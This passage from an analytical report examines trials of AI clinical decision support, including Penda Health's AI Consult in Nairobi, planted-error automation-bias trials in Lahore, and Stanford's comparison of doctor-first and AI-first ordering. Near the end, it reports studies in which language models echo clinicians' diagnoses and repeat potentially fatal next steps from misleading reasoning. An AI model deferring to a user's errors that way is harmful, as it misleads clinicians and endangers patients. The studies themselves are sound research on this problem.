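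Other developers have replaced fixed rules with machine learning. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) describes MedGuard, which flagged about 10,000 of 438,596 prescriptions (2.28%). Doctors accepted 56.55% of the alerts, a much higher rate than is usual for rule-based alerts. However, they could accept an alert by adding a missing diagnosis to the record, which may leave the prescription unchanged. The acceptance rate therefore does not measure how many patients avoided a dangerous drug.

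Sheba Medical Center in Israel uses a similar system, MedAware. According to *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026), MedAware produced close to 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's rule-based software and "over 8 times as many prescribing changes". The second figure could mean eight times as many changes in total, which would be a large improvement, or eight times as many per alert. If it is per alert, total changes fell by about 92%, and the hospital would need to know whether the lost changes mattered.

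Some developers train software to suppress alerts by learning how each prescriber responds to them. This is risky because, in the outpatient figures, prescribers dismissed kidney and allergy alerts at almost the same rate, so software that learned only from their clicks would silence both groups about equally. It would remove many useless allergy alerts, but also many kidney alerts that prescribers should have followed. The hospital would also stop collecting overrides for the silenced alerts, and so lose the evidence of its mistake. To keep that evidence, it could continue generating the alerts without displaying them (as the Copenhagen trial did with half of its cardiac arrest alerts) and check a sample against the patients' charts.

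## Nairobi: AI checks on clinicians' notes and prescriptions

Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, uses a tool called AI Consult, in which a language model checks the whole visit, from the patient's history to the prescription, whereas drug alerts only compare a single order with a list of known dangers. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the first large test of AI Consult.

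Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, a non-doctor who can diagnose and prescribe after three years of training and a year's internship. Clinical officers in Kenya often have no senior colleague to consult, so a second opinion is presumably more useful to them than it would be in a large hospital.

### How AI Consult checks a visit

An officer might see a child with a cough and a runny nose, type her notes, enter a diagnosis of viral infection and prescribe an antibiotic, which does nothing against viruses. Each time she leaves a field, the software sends what she has entered so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model's instructions include a summary of clinical guidelines, facts about Penda's clinics and examples of problems that warrant each colour. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

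- Green is a check mark and means no concerns.
- Yellow is a bell that the officer can open or ignore.
- Red is a pop-up that she must view and acknowledge before she can continue.

The model gives the antibiotic a red warning. If the officer removes the antibiotic, the model checks again. She can also acknowledge the warning and leave the prescription as it is.

Penda reached this design by trial and error. An early version checked the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Another version had no green mark, so officers waited in case a warning was coming. Penda also had to relax the rules for incomplete histories, which were triggering too many red warnings, but missing vital signs still triggered one.

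The tool interrupted officers only for serious concerns, marked red, but these were still common. When the rollout began, the model's first response was red in at least one category in about 45% of visits. Penda's officers could therefore expect a pop-up with nearly every second patient, whereas Copenhagen's dispatchers saw one alert every 12 days.

### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. The study compared 20,589 visits to 57 officers who had the tool with 18,990 visits to 49 who did not. For officers without the tool, the software ran in "shadow mode". It still checked their notes and stored the model's responses, but did not show them to the officers.

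OpenAI selected 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to rate a random sample of 5,666 visits. The physicians did not know which officers had the tool, or that the study concerned AI. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The main results cover visits from 1 March, when officers had had a month to get used to the tool.

| Part of the visit | Errors without AI Consult | Errors with AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
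|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

The error rates here are strikingly high. They are calculated from the reductions Korom and colleagues report and their estimates of how many visits it takes to avoid one error. *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, warns that the unusual error measure and high starting rates may have inflated the gains. The raters also agreed only slightly more often than chance on whether a visit contained an error. This is a good reason to doubt that treatment went wrong in half of all visits, but a weaker reason to doubt the comparison, because raters who don't know which group a visit belongs to will make careless judgements about both groups.

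Korom and colleagues project that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda and treatment errors in 29,000. These projections assume 400,000 visits, which seems to be every visit that Penda records, including people who come only to buy medicine or have a laboratory test. The study excluded such visits, and without them the figures would be nearer 14,000 and 18,000. The median visit also took longer with the tool (16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0 without it). That is about 48 extra minutes for each treatment error avoided, though the same time also went toward the other improvements.

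A larger problem is that the raters saw only the notes, so an officer who wrote "chest clear" without listening to a child's chest would look more thorough than one who listened and wrote nothing. AI Consult prompts officers to add detail to those notes, and by the end of the study officers with the tool were writing about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for the others. History-taking improved most, and it is also where better care is hardest to distinguish from better writing. When GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, did the rating, the reduction in treatment errors rose from 12.7% to 21.5%. The paper acknowledges that this could happen if officers had partly learned to write what a language model rates highly. But physicians also found fewer wrong prescriptions, which better wording alone would not easily explain.

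Penda built the tool, OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, and 17 of the paper's 18 authors worked for one of the two organisations. Blinding the raters gives some protection against bias, but not against bias in the choice of what to measure. The study measured how full the notes were, and a tool that checks notes was likely to do well on that.

### Whether patients did better

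Penda telephones patients eight days after a visit. Among those treated by officers with AI Consult, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Fewer than four in ten patients answered. Their reports may also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Patients who received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek help elsewhere (7.9% did, against 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones), presumably because many had got the medicine they came for.

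A second trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025. The researchers counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a return visit with the same symptoms, an emergency referral or a missed diagnosis. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged each case without knowing whether the officer had the tool.

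Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The two groups were spread unevenly across clinics, with one clinic contributing 1,088 patients to the first group and 401 to the second. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). That is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Neither the unadjusted nor the adjusted result is good evidence of a benefit.

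The trial could have missed a worthwhile effect. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, which is a large effect to expect from software when 98% of patients do well anyway. The trial also began four days after the earlier rollout ended. If the new random assignment ignored the old one, about half of the control group had just spent 11 weeks with AI Consult, and anything they had learned from it would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

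The panel did find better records with the tool. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. The trial found no difference in more specific checks, such as whether feverish patients received antibiotics correctly, but some of these checks involved only a few dozen patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no part in the research. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

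### Warnings left in red

Penda's managers mainly track the share of visits that are "left in red". A visit counts if the model's last response in any category was red, meaning that the model was still flagging a problem when the officer finished. They also track how often visits start in red, which shows how good officers' first entries are.

| | Officers with AI Consult | Officers in shadow mode |
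|---|---|---|
| Left in red, start of study | 35–40% | 35–40% |
| Left in red, end of study | 20% | 40% |
| Started in red, start of study | 45% | 45–50% |
| Started in red, end of study | 35% | 45–50% |

This measure of overrides has advantages over counting dismissed alerts. It comes from ordinary use and requires no extra clicks. It also depends on what the officer finally entered, so closing a pop-up and then fixing the prescription counts as fixing it. Shadow mode adds a comparison that most hospitals lack, with officers who saw no warnings. At first, officers who saw the warnings left about as many problems unresolved as those who didn't, so the warnings were changing almost nothing. Penda could not have learned this from the override rate of the officers who saw them.

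The measure does not show why a warning stayed red. Korom and colleagues say the officer may not have seen it, may not have read it, or may have read it and disagreed. An infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died after a visit in which AI Consult produced several red warnings recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. This happened early in the rollout, when red warnings did not appear reliably and the system did not yet track whether officers had acknowledged them. The recorded advice therefore does not prove that the officer ignored it.

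A young adult with chest pain also died after seeing an officer in the other group. The model had again produced red warnings, but nobody could see them in shadow mode. Shadow mode is valuable for research, but a clinic that uses it will sometimes have a warning on record about a patient who was harmed, and should decide in advance what to tell the family.

Red also does not always mean that the officer was wrong. Physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the diagnosis was left in red, compared with 35% for yellow and 21% for green. The colours were therefore informative for diagnoses, but more than half of the diagnoses left in red contained no meaningful error. For tests, the colours had no relation to the error rate. One officer complained of getting a red for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting up all medicine, a case where leaving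 the warning in red was the right decision.

The second trial provides better evidence on this point, because its panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings along with what officers did about them.

| Panel's view of the advice | Fully followed | Partly followed | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate (918) | 180 | 532 | 206 |
| Neutral (40) | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate (42) | 9 | 16 | 17 |

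Officers rejected 40% of the bad advice and 22% of the good advice, so they were exercising some judgement. But they followed bad advice at least partly in 25 of 42 cases. They also rejected far more good advice than bad in total, because there was much more good advice.

The panel considered only 18 of the 232 refusals justified. Officers refused about that many unsafe recommendations, so the panel may have treated nearly every refusal of sound advice as a mistake. Some of those officers may have had good reasons for refusing. Korom and colleagues describe buttons for rating a response with a thumb up or down, but do not mention a field for explaining a refusal.

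### Better software or better management

The share of visits left in red fell only after Penda's managers intervened. During the first month, officers had little beyond initial training. From March, respected colleagues at each clinic acted as champions and coached the others every week. Managers discussed real cases in which a red warning had improved care. They sent each officer their left-in-red rate and how it ranked among their colleagues', which surprised many officers. They also persuaded officers who wrote their notes late to write them during the visit, since a warning about a prescription is little use once the patient has the medicine.

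The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3% in the first month to 12.7% afterwards, and the reduction in diagnostic errors grew from 6.4% to 16.0%. Korom and colleagues take this as evidence for active management, which probably did help, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest. A rough calculation from their confidence intervals gives p-values of about 0.07 for the change in treatment and 0.18 for the change in diagnosis, and the reduction in testing errors shrank slightly. Penda also fixed the software during the first month, after managers watching officers at work found that its responses were arriving too late to be useful. No group received the faster software without the coaching, so the study cannot separate their effects.

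The first month shows that a capable model with a mandatory pop-up was not enough. A hospital that buys such a tool without working to fit it into the clinic should not expect Penda's later results.

Ranking officers on this figure, however, can discourage them from rejecting bad warnings. By the end of the study, the officer at the 10th percentile left no visits in red, down from 20%. That officer may have become excellent, or may have stopped rejecting the model's warnings. About 4% of the red warnings in the second trial were unsafe or inappropriate, and an officer who rightly rejects one gets a worse score. Managers could reduce the pressure to accept every warning by reviewing a sample of visits left in red, removing the justified ones from the officer's score, and praising officers who catch the model's mistakes as well as those who accept its corrections.

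### What changes when the clinician writes first

Because the officer enters a diagnosis before the model comments on it, she has to form her own view. The software also stores what she entered, what the model advised and what she finally decided. An investigator can therefore see whether the advice changed her mind, which is impossible when the advice comes first. (Researchers have tested in experiments whether the doctor or the AI should answer first.)

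The original version of AI Consult also checked the officer's notes, but only when the officer pressed a button. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use rose from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months in 2024. Some officers used it only for cases they found difficult, which left out cases where they were confident but wrong. The automatic check was partly a response to that problem.

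AI Consult's checks depend on what the notes contain. In three of the 12 patient safety reports from the 2025 rollout, it could not have helped because the necessary details were never entered or the patient left before care was complete. It can, however, flag missing information, prompting the clinical officer to return to the patient. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a Nairobi clinical officer, Njeri, who heard a sign of a possible heart defect while listening to an infant's chest. She says AI Consult helped her find it and that she would otherwise have missed it. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

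The model can also approve a mistake the officer has already made. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had Kenyan doctors review 1,469 visits in which officers had used the button version. Officers changed nothing in 62% of these visits. The doctors found harmful advice in 115 visits, and in 67 of those (58%) it appeared at least partly in the final notes. Where the officer's first notes posed a risk, the advice led to a full or partial correction in only 22% of cases.

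The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that officers preferred bad advice to good, although Agweyu and colleagues say that harmful guidance was much more likely to be acted upon. An officer must change a risky plan to correct it, whereas harmful advice may require no change. When the researchers audited the 37 most serious cases, they found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the officer had already entered. An officer who carries on with her own mistake after the model approves it has lost a chance to be corrected, and may now be more confident, but she has not really adopted the model's advice.

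### Whether officers learned or relied on the check

The share of visits that started in red fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool and stayed about the same in shadow mode. It would have risen if officers had written less carefully because they expected the model to catch their mistakes. First entries for treatment improved by about 10 to 15 percentage points, as did those for history-taking. History-taking comes first in a visit, so the improvement was not just a result of earlier warnings during the same visit.

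This is fairly good evidence against growing carelessness, at least over 11 weeks. It is weaker evidence that officers became better clinicians, because they may have learned which phrases make the tool show green, and their managers had given them a reason to. The study also measured their first entries only while the tool was switched on. Obong'o and colleagues did not study dependence on the tool, and Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on automated reasoning could erode skills.

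Penda could test this easily because it already has shadow mode. It could hide the warnings from a random group of officers experienced with AI Consult for a month and have physicians re-examine some of their patients, so that the test did not depend on the notes. If those officers still made fewer mistakes than colleagues who had never used the tool, they would have learned something from it. If they made more, Penda would need a plan for internet outages, which officers already name as one of the tool's main problems.

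## Lahore and Stanford: doctors given AI advice that was sometimes wrong

In Nairobi, the bad advice that clinical officers received arose by chance, and those cases may have been harder than the rest. Researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan deliberately wrote errors into the advice, so they could compare doctors who saw right advice with doctors who saw wrong advice on the same case.

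### Planted errors in Lahore

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the first trial, led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and run from June to August 2025. All 44 participating doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, read a recommendation from ChatGPT (GPT-4o).

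The researchers offered half the doctors six recommendations without errors and the other half six recommendations with errors in three of them. The trial's registration, which appears in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but identifiable by a trained doctor.

In an invented example, a woman has a swollen calf and sudden breathlessness, which suggest a blood clot in the lung. The sound recommendation puts the clot first, and the altered one puts pneumonia first. The doctor writes an answer, and assessors who do not know which version the doctor was offered mark it under this scheme:

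| Part of the answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Three possible diagnoses | 1 for each plausible one |
| Findings for and against each diagnosis | 1 for each correct response |
| Most likely diagnosis | 18 for the best answer, 9 for a reasonable one |
| Up to three next steps | 1 each, or 0.5 if partly correct |

If each diagnosis can earn one point for supporting findings and one for opposing findings, the maximum score is 30 points, and the final choice accounts for 60% of it. A doctor who lists the clot but settles on pneumonia can therefore score at most 40%, or 70% if the assessors consider pneumonia reasonable.

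Doctors who were offered only sound recommendations scored an average of 84.9%, and those who were offered some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the most likely diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%.

These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors did not lower scores on the other three, the gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those participants, the gap among them was about 40 points per flawed case.

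### Why training and free choice were not enough

Doctors who can choose when to consult ChatGPT presumably do so most when they are unsure, which is when they are least able to recognise a wrong answer. Making consultation optional may therefore be a weak safeguard, even though it lets confident doctors leave ChatGPT alone.

Training has a similar limit, because doctors who have learned that language models make mistakes must still check each recommendation against the case to see whether it contains one. The doctors had an average of 12.5 minutes for each case, including writing the answer. The part of the course on prompting probably helped little, because the researchers had prepared the recommendations in advance.

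The trial does not show that the training was useless, because all 44 doctors had received it and there was no untrained group for comparison. Without the course, the gap might have been 25 points.

The marking scheme also required every doctor to write down findings for and against each diagnosis. Asking for reasons is often proposed as a way to make people think before they accept advice, but wrong advice still had a large effect here. As with the training, no comparison group was allowed to skip this step.

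### Is the bias about automation?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information harms diagnostic reasoning whatever its source, so the result does not necessarily show a bias specific to automation. A wrong diagnosis in a referral letter may mislead a doctor just as easily.

This objection seems right. The trial compared wrong advice from ChatGPT with right advice from ChatGPT, and any doctor who uses advice will do better with right advice. Doctors could score the same in both groups only by ignoring the advice, which would also mean losing its benefit when it is right. The 14-point gap therefore combines the harm from wrong advice with the lost benefit of right advice, and the trial could not separate them because it had no group without advice.

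A Spanish study shows how much difference such a group can make. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. Diagnostic software listened to every consultation but showed its suggestions in only 140. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 56.9% of the time (29 of 51), compared with 40.4% (19 of 47) for doctors who could not.

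Without the second figure, a reader might have blamed the software for all 29 errors. In fact, the doctors would probably have made most of them anyway, because a diagnosis that tempts a language model often tempts a doctor too. The remaining difference of about 17 points was not statistically significant. (The authors include staff of Medsys AI, which makes the software.)

To settle the dispute, a trial would need five groups working on the same cases:

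- doctors who receive no advice
- doctors who receive right advice labelled as ChatGPT's
- doctors who receive wrong advice labelled as ChatGPT's
- doctors who receive the same right advice labelled as a senior colleague's
- doctors who receive the same wrong advice labelled as a senior colleague's

Suppose doctors score 75% without advice, 65% with wrong advice from the "colleague" and 60% with the same advice from "ChatGPT". Wrong advice would lower scores by ten points whatever its source, and the ChatGPT label would lower them by another five. The groups given right advice help test whether the ChatGPT label makes doctors worse at telling good advice from bad or just makes them follow all advice more closely. Based on the precision of the Lahore trial, each wrong-advice group would need about 60 doctors to detect a five-point difference between them, which is feasible.

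Labelling advice as AI-generated may make some doctors less likely to accept it. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review of earlier experiments, reports that people with negative views of AI accepted advice more often when they believed it came from a human.

An untreated clot harms the patient whichever explanation is correct, but the hospital's best remedy depends on the explanation. If doctors trust software more than they would trust a colleague, warnings about the software could help. If they are vulnerable to any plausible suggestion, whatever its source, warnings will achieve less, and the hospital needs a way to catch wrong suggestions before or after doctors read them.

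### A traffic light from three other models

The Lahore group tried the first half of that in a second trial. For *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time three of the recommendations contained planted errors for every doctor. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging the judgements of three language models from different families.

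Doctors with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it averaged about 15 points on each. That would be a useful improvement, though the interval also allows for a very small one. Doctors received both pieces of information together, so the trial cannot show which of them helped. The rating is more likely to have helped, because the benchmark figure is the same for every case and doctors cannot use it to decide which recommendation to doubt.

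The Swedish dispatchers almost entirely ignored their red and orange marks, so colour coding does not always help. The number beside the Lahore light may have made its meaning clearer.

The researchers planned for 50 participants, according to the registration on Clinical Trials Finder, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, but the trial ended with 72. If they decided to continue after seeing early results, the finding is less certain than its p-value of 0.016 suggests, but they may simply have found more volunteers.

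### When the rating is wrong too

The Lahore researchers wrote the errors themselves, so there was no particular reason for the three rating models to make the same ones. But when ChatGPT makes a mistake on its own, other language models may make it too, because they are trained on much the same medical literature. The light would then turn green on a wrong answer.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what doctors would do then. In the study, 46 doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered unaided, then saw a language model's answer with passages from textbooks and guidelines. They judged whether each passage supported the model's answer, and could change their own.

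The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 decisions, the doctor started with the right answer and the model was wrong. Doctors kept their answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where no passage seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one passage did.

At those rates, if 100 doctors were initially right and each then received a wrong recommendation, about 14 would give up the right answer when a traffic light warned against 90 of the recommendations. If it warned against only 50, about 37 would. This assumes that doctors would treat a green light as they treated a supportive passage. The numbers are only a rough guide, because the rates come from few decisions and the researchers did not assign the supportive passages at random. They do suggest that a hospital should test such a light on errors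 the model actually makes and count how many it marks green.

A stated accuracy figure can also mislead. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, told 48 participants that an AI for classifying heart sounds was 96% accurate. More than a third were final-year medical students and the rest were doctors. The researchers then lowered the AI's accuracy over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%.

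Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Only 12.5% reported noticing the decline unprompted, and 37.5% did when asked about changes in the system. Participants' confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the AI, and the researchers suspect that the 96% figure contributed to this. A benchmark measures a model's performance on past test cases, and a doctor who relies on it may mistake the model's fault for their own.

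### Stanford: who should answer first

In the Lahore trials, doctors could read the advice before forming a view. An alternative is to make them commit to a view first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026) to learn why access to an accurate model, GPT-4, had barely helped doctors in the earlier trial of open-ended diagnosis.

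The new trial, led from Stanford, used a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case independently, then produce a table of where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, with a criticism of each diagnosis. Seventy American doctors had an hour for up to six written cases. In the AI-first group, 27 doctors saw the model's analysis before giving their own. In the doctor-first group, 43 doctors answered using ordinary sources such as Google or PubMed, pasted their answers into the system, and then kept or revised them.

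| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary sources | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The paper's abstract gives the AI's score as 90%, which seems to be the median. The three-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a ten-point difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

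The Stanford scores are not comparable with those from Lahore. The best final diagnosis earned 2 of 19 points at Stanford and 18 of about 30 in Lahore, so a Stanford doctor could choose the wrong disease and still score well.

The 75% figure also needs care because it comes from the doctor-first group's first answers. When these doctors improved to 82%, part of the gain may have come from looking at the case again. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, so the AI sometimes made good answers worse.

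The Stanford trial doesn't show that AI-first is the safer order, because it had no planted errors and the model scored 12 points higher than the doctors. With a model that much better, anything that draws doctors towards its answers will tend to raise their scores, but it would lower them on the cases where the model is wrong. A hospital worried about those cases needs a trial that uses the Stanford design with planted errors like those in Lahore.

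### Each drawn to the other's answer

Everett and colleagues suspected that advice is more persuasive when doctors read it before making up their minds. Doctors who answered first also showed signs of being persuaded. Of these 43 doctors, 14 asked the system nothing further, but all 14 changed something after reading its analysis.

The doctors' answers also influenced the model, even though it was instructed to finish its own analysis before considering them. The researchers compared 29 cases from each group. The model's own analysis contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when it had not seen the doctor's answer, and in 48% when it had.

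This is a serious weakness in a second opinion. In the group, 97% of the doctors said that seeing the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their list of diagnoses, but some of the agreement they saw was the AI repeating their own views. An investigator who later reads in the record that doctor and AI agreed could make the same mistake and count one opinion as two.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published hospital cases. They gave the models each case alone, then with a doctor's reasoning. When the reasoning was expert and included the right diagnosis, the models listed that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often, partly by copying it. When the doctor's list of diagnoses left it out, the models found it 5.4 points less often on average.

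The loss varied widely between models. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points of accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost none. The misleading reasoning contained harmful next steps, some of which clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal steps, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting repeated 11.1%. In three models that the researchers tested, saying that the doctor was uncertain restored the accuracy lost to misleading reasoning.

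A simpler safeguard is for the software to send the model the case without the doctor's answer, store the model's analysis, and then compare the two. This works for a written case, but it is harder in a clinic where the doctor's notes are the model's only source of information. Penda's tool in Nairobi receives the officer's diagnosis before commenting on it, which may be one reason the earlier version sometimes endorsed mistaken plans.

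### Does answering first protect against wrong advice?

Evidence on whether doctors follow wrong AI advice is mixed. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* summarises a study by Xu and colleagues, published in August 2026, in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. Doctors generally stayed accurate when the AI was wrong, but they deferred to it more when they saw its answer before forming their own, especially if it came with a fluent explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

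Schlicker and colleagues found no such protection. The half of their participants who classified each heart sound before seeing the AI's answer did no better overall than the others. In the final block, where the AI was always wrong, those who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI first. The first group's unaided answers had not become worse, so they were giving up correct answers after seeing the AI's. The researchers had also paired each recording in that block with the wrong visual display, so confusion may partly explain the result.

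The dermatology doctors studied by Chanda and colleagues also all answered before seeing the model's advice, but they still abandoned a right answer in 17 of the 48 decisions where the model gave a different, wrong answer. Writing an answer down seems to make people think about the case, but it gives them little reason to defend that answer against conflicting advice from a machine with a reputation for accuracy.

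A good argument for the doctor-first order is still that its records show whether the advice changed the doctor's mind, as the Nairobi records do. A hospital can then count how often the advice led doctors to change right answers to wrong ones.

### When experience contradicts the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments, with 223 doctors in total, that tested whether doctors would correct a faulty AI system after seeing its results. Each doctor treated 60 imaginary patients who had an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

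| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Doctors' rating of the drug, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Doctors' rating of the drug, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |

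In the first experiment, the labels led doctors to withhold an effective drug. Among 30 patients labelled "less sensitive", about five more would have recovered if doctors had treated them as often as the others.

The doctors had some reason to keep believing the labels. The typical doctor in that experiment treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. In groups that small, recovery rates can differ by up to about 28 percentage points by chance, so a doctor could not rule out a moderate difference between the two kinds of patient from the results they saw. Vinas and colleagues also acknowledge that deferring to a classification may be sensible when the disease is unfamiliar and the doctor knows nothing else about the patients.

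The doctors' mistake in the second experiment is harder to excuse. The typical doctor treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated. About 70% of each group recovered, yet the doctors rated the useless drug as moderately effective. This mistake is more about the drug than the AI, since people often credit a treatment when most patients recover anyway.

No doctors in the experiments received the same labels from a human source. In a similar earlier study with members of the public, the researchers did not say the classification came from an AI, and they found the same pattern. This fits the argument of Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu that the problem is not specific to automation.

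Even direct feedback may not stop clinicians from accepting wrong advice. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, showed 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 recommendations, 11 of them wrong. After each decision, participants learned whether the AI had been right. They still accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the right ones. They reported less trust in the wrong recommendations than in the right ones, so a survey of trust would have made their behaviour look safer than it was. Most participants were nurses, who may not normally make diagnoses of this kind.

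One doctor sees too few outcomes to notice that a model's accuracy has fallen from 90% to 80%, but a hospital can pool thousands. Schlicker and colleagues suggest giving more of this monitoring to hospitals and developers, which seems much more promising than asking each doctor to stay vigilant.

### Explanations and more time

Explaining the advice is a popular remedy, but it has a poor record. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. In another study it describes, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors. Explanations help doctors who use them to find flaws in the advice, but wrong advice can come with a convincing explanation.

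The dermatology study included source passages to make checking easier, and doctors had to judge every passage before giving a final answer. This made them read the evidence, but it did not reliably stop them from mistaking a passage on the right topic for one that proved the answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that software should indicate whether a source establishes the answer or only concerns the same subject. That would probably help if the software made this distinction correctly.

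A forced delay would give doctors more time to think. Indirect evidence on whether that would help comes from *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in which pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without time pressure. In 560 assessments with AI support, the AI's advice led them to correct 29 wrong judgements and overturn 38 right ones. They overturned right judgements at about the same rate, 7%, with or without time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger under time pressure. More time might therefore make errors smaller without making people less likely to follow bad advice. In an emergency, the delay itself could also harm the patient.

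Of these remedies, the second opinion from other models has the best direct evidence, though this comes from one trial with planted errors. Unlike the others, it gives doctors new information about the particular recommendation. Most of the others rely on doctors thinking harder about the information they already have.

### What written cases leave out

A written case already contains the relevant facts. On a real shift, a doctor has to decide what to ask, what to examine and which tests to order, and wrong advice can lead them to stop looking too early. The Stanford researchers point out that their cases assumed these skills instead of testing them. They also note that language models learn from many texts that resemble such cases, so the models may perform better on them than they would in a clinic.

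Bad advice could have a larger or smaller effect in real work than in the trials. It could be larger because doctors are tired and other patients interrupt them. It could be smaller because they can see that the patient looks worse than the advice implies, order a blood test, or ask a colleague. A later scan may also correct a wrong diagnosis, which the trials would have counted as wrong. And doctors may check more carefully when a mistake could kill someone.

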